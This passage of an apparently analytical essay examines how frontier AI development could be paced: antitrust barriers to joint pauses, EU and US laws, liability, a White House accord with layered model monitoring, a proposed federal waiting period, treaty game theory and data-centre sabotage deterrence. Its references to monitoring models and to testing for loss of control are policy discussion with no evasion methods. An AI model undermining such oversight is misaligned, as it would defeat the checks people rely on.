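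A limit on training scale keeps capability growth gradual only if small increases in computing power bring small increases in capability. Broad measures mostly support this assumption. Claude Fable 5.2's record score on Epoch's capabilities index was only slightly above GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI's text-prediction chart showed only a modest gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model.

But averages can hide an abrupt change in what a model can do. Suppose a cyberattack requires 100 consecutive actions without a mistake. A model that gets each action right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. An evaluator who counted only successful attacks would see almost none and then a sudden jump, while one who measured errors per action would notice the improvement earlier. The consequences would still be abrupt, because a working attack matters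 much more than a nearly working one.

Better training methods could cause a real jump in capability without more computing power. A limit on training scale would not prevent such a jump, so developers would also need to test each model before using it widely.

Growth can also become too fast for an agreement without any sudden jump. METR's November finding about Anthropic's models is evidence of acceleration, though it comes from one company and one kind of task. If research ran five times as fast, checks would have to happen about every 18 days instead of every three months to keep the steps the same size. Developers could avoid rescheduling the checks by tying them to measured capability, but they would have to test models during training, since a model might pass several checkpoints in a single run.

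## What can governments add?

A check between steps helps only if someone can block the next step, and a government can give itself that power by law. It can then stop a developer that breaches the rules before the irreversible move. The law can also bind developers that would never have signed a voluntary agreement.

The first payoff table shows roughly how much early action by a regulator could lower the fine needed to deter a breach. In that table, a developer gained 21.2 points by racing alone instead of pacing with its rival. If a regulator caught 80% of breaches but could only fine the developer afterwards, the fine would have to be at least 26.5. If it stopped the same 80% in time and put the developer back where it would have been under pacing, a fine of 5.3 would be enough. The developer is also more likely to pay the smaller fine, because it has not won anything yet.

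### When an agreement to pause breaks the law

Without a government's help, developers that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement regardless of their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are among these, and that a joint pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

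The risk depends on the design. Felstead applies the law to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Medium | One developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| Developers sign a pause agreement with each other | High | They directly limit output |
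| A statute requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the risks to outsiders are catastrophic, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages. In the example of five developers who each gained 10 from pacing together, a 20% chance of a judgment costing 50 would cancel the gain.

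European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions those that limit technical development. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

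Unlike that agreement, which kept cars dirtier, a pause would aim to make AI safer. European law does allow an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, but only if consumers share the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. The last condition would be the hardest to meet for a pause that included every leading developer.

### An exemption with few supporters

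Amodei's September essay suggested that coordination might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Accounts differ on how broad the requested waiver is. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for safety work, while Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

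Officials of both parties were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, said genuine work on safety and security needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

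Independent experts mostly agreed with the officials. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition lawyers and scholars whether a safety slowdown needed special protection. The most common answer was that an exemption would be a mistake but guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors.

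New guidance might come from the Justice Department and the FTC, which are revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A developer can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But according to Mondaq, guidance binds only the agency's own enforcement decisions, so private plaintiffs and individual states could still sue. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a new lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

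The existing models for guidance also address information sharing, which matters less for an irreversible move than agreements on training limits or release dates. In 2014, the agencies reassured companies that wanted to share technical information about cyberattacks. AI developers could probably rely on similar reasoning to warn each other about a dangerous capability, but they could not safely rely on it to agree on limits or dates. The legal problem largely disappears if the government imposes the limits itself.

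### Fines in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make it restrict or withdraw a model. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

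A fine that size could easily exceed what a developer saves by skipping a test, but not the value of a decisive lead. Withdrawing a model does not remove copies of weights that have already been published. The Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so it is poorly suited to catching a developer that keeps its best model in-house and uses it to build the next one.

California's and New York's laws are more useful for revealing a breach than for punishing it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects whistleblowers. But its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share offering. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect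 in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The value of a developer's reports depends on who checks them. thezvi supports independent audits but doubts that anyone knows how to write a reporting requirement that Meta or Musk's company couldn't meet with an uninformative document. Auditors need the power to reject a report, and someone has to stop the developer when they reject one.

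### Liability and its ceiling

Under ordinary liability law, a developer that fails to take reasonable care has to compensate the people it harms. The prospect of paying can discourage carelessness before an accident. This works best for accidents the company could afford to pay for. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so if it risks causing $10 trillion of harm, liability gives it a financial reason to consider at most a tenth of the damage.

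In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Both points make sense for irreversible moves. A safety rule can stop a dangerous training run before it harms anyone, while liability gives developers a reason to avoid accidents that the rule's writers did not foresee.

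The US government has been looking for ways to apply existing laws to AI. The White House created a task force to consider how existing liability law applies to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December, the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's AI controls. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what systems may do without approval. It creates no new offence and covers businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

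### Four layers of self-policing

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits its signatories to more than most company policies do. They agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and maintain four layers of control. They would monitor their models during training and deployment, have internal teams check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors to test both, and have a committee of independent directors review the audits and enforce repairs.

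The accord is weak at its last layer, the company's directors. They owe their duties to the company, and if they decide that a breach is worthwhile, nobody above them can overrule them. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also sets no limit on speed, so a developer could comply fully and still race.

Governments could enforce the accord indirectly, to some extent. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promises controls it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. A company that broke the accord could therefore face legal penalties, but only after someone found out, and it could avoid them by openly withdrawing its promise.

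### A waiting period that a regulator can extend

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of one another on 30 November. Altman and Brockman wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each of the proposed limits on superintelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

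Amodei's proposal was the most specific. In June he had asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay outlines a federal law in five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing in general.

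Under the proposal described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to assess a new frontier model when training or internal use began, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers could not use a much more capable model to help build later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend that period.

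The right to extend the wait matters more than its length. A fixed wait of 90 days only delays the handover of research to a dangerous system by 90 days. An agency that can extend the wait can make it illegal for the developer to begin the irreversible step until the evaluators are satisfied. Together with the power to block training, this would give an outsider the right to refuse, which Anthropic's own 14-day wait does not.

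Amodei prefers that the regulator block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than limit computing power. This would catch a developer whose model improved sharply through better methods rather than more chips. But he leaves the thresholds to the agency and proposes no numbers, so it is unclear exactly when the regulator would block a model. Once the agency had set the thresholds, developers would know the limit, as they would with a shared test. They would not have to trust one another to respect it, because the regulator could penalise anyone who crossed it.

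The exemption for safety work could be a loophole, because research on controlling a model often also makes it more useful. Someone with access to the developer's internal systems would have to check what the new model was doing during the wait, which is one reason the embedded evaluators belong in the same law.

### Whom would the rules protect?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

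His economics are sound. A compliance bill of $50 million is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion and 25% for one that takes in $200 million. But Amodei's law would exempt most of the small custom models he mentions, so the objection applies mainly to a low-revenue challenger near the frontier.

The waiting period could reduce a leader's advantage. A leader three months ahead would have to wait 90 days before using its new model in research, which would give followers time to catch up if they do not yet have a model that triggers the rule. A law written only to protect the leaders would probably leave out the waiting period.

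Sacks made a similar charge in October 2025 against Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed their warnings. But a sincere proposal can still entrench the company that makes it. A law could reduce this problem by subsidising tests for small developers and letting the regulator, instead of the companies, choose the auditors.

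Congress had passed none of this by early December. The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have improved the chances of a safety law.

An American law would still not bind China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

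### Treaties without a court

No authority above states can make them keep a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing. This means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such a treaty can be large when cooperation gains little, but tends to be small when cooperation would gain a lot.

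A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose eight states each choose how much to hold back. Each unit of restraint by any state adds 1 to every state's payoff, and holding back by *q* lowers a state's own payoff by *q*²/2. A state acting alone holds back by 1, because any more would lower its payoff. If *k* states sign a treaty and choose what is best for them as a group, each holds back by *k*.

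| Treaty members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Payoff of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5 | – |
| 3 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 19.5 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 32 | – | 49.5 |

A treaty of all eight members would more than quadruple everyone's payoff, but a member that left would do better still. The other seven would then cut their restraint from 8 to 7, since it now benefits only seven members. They have no reason to punish the deserter more harshly, because that would hurt them too. The largest treaty that survives has three members.

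With only two states, the same formulas give each a payoff of 2 if they cooperate and 1.5 if either leaves, so the treaty holds. A deal between the United States and China would avoid the problem Barrett finds with larger numbers of states, as long as no third state could build the most capable systems. But each would also have to notice the other leaving in time to respond.

Governments can use trade restrictions to encourage other countries to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined. An AI treaty could deny advanced chips to non-members. This restriction would be hard to evade because so few companies make the chips, and it would take effect before an outsider could build a dangerous system.

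### When a moratorium suits both states

A treaty is easier to keep if each state would pause even without one. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Safe Harmony". It is possible only if the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence is several times the gain from winning. Governments can lower the required multiple by making defeat less harmful, for example with a treaty that shares the benefits. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a loser that gets nothing and one that gets 30% of the value of a safe win.

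| Outcome | Loss needed if the loser gets nothing | Loss needed if the loser gets 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states can sustain a joint pause | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Two equal states each pause whatever the other does | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| A follower pauses behind a leader with an 88% chance of winning | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The last row matters most for the United States and China. In the earlier example, where a disaster was three times as bad as winning was good, a guaranteed 30% share would make the follower pause too. The leader would have to make that promise believable beforehand, because it could refuse to share after winning.

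In this model, the export controls on chips that Amodei wants to keep make the follower less willing to pause, but also less likely to overtake a leader that pauses. If tighter controls raise the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 98%, the loss needed to make the follower pause rises from 3.6 to 4.1 times the gain. But a follower that races while the leader pauses then overtakes the leader only 8% of the time, instead of 38%.

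Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll is evidence of public support, but it doesn't show how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh an AI disaster against losing the race. Two of the paper's authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban and carried out the poll, though the paper says another poll supports the result. The paper's model does not depend on the polls, and it shows that critics are wrong to assume that self-interest always favours racing.

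### Threatening the data centres

If states cannot agree, they may try to stop each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state rushes to achieve AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. They believe this threat already exists because large data centres are vulnerable. They want states to make it more predictable by clarifying how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

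Sabotage, unlike ordinary retaliation, happens before a developer gains a decisive lead. In the repeated game, cooperation failed once a breach had more than a 37.5% chance of winning outright. If rivals could detect and stop half of all breaches, a breach would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 75% chance of success without interference.

The main criticism, which Jason Ross Arnold makes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a dash for superintelligence, unlike a missile launch, may look like ordinary research. Suppose intelligence agencies detect 80% of real dashes and wrongly suspect 10% of ordinary projects, and one project in twenty is a dash. About 70% of their alarms would then be false. A state that attacked on every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

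The threat may also not be credible, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres risks a war that could be worse than losing the race. Cyberattacks are safer for the attacker but may only delay a project. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide and scatter its chips, which would make a treaty harder to verify. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so clear rules are better than none. That is a fair reason to discuss escalation, but it doesn't show that states should rely on sabotage.

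In the simplest model in Root's RAND analysis, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Sabotage in that model results from failed cooperation rather than serving as a threat that sustains it. Adding repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all made the rivalry less stable. Only the cumulative risks he added last favoured cooperation.

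### Washington and Beijing

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it cannot replace inspections because each government decides what to report. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

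ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers without removing either side's deterrent, and argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage.

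The comparison with missiles is flawed because a few months of secret AI self-improvement might produce a decisive lead, whereas a country that secretly built a few extra missiles gained little, since its rival could still retaliate. The easiest agreements on Amodei's list would do the least to prevent such a lead, although they could give both governments practice in inspecting and reporting.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before negotiating with China, partly to show China that it is serious. If China proved determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. China could use the pause to catch up, so the plan depends on the United States noticing this and restarting in time.
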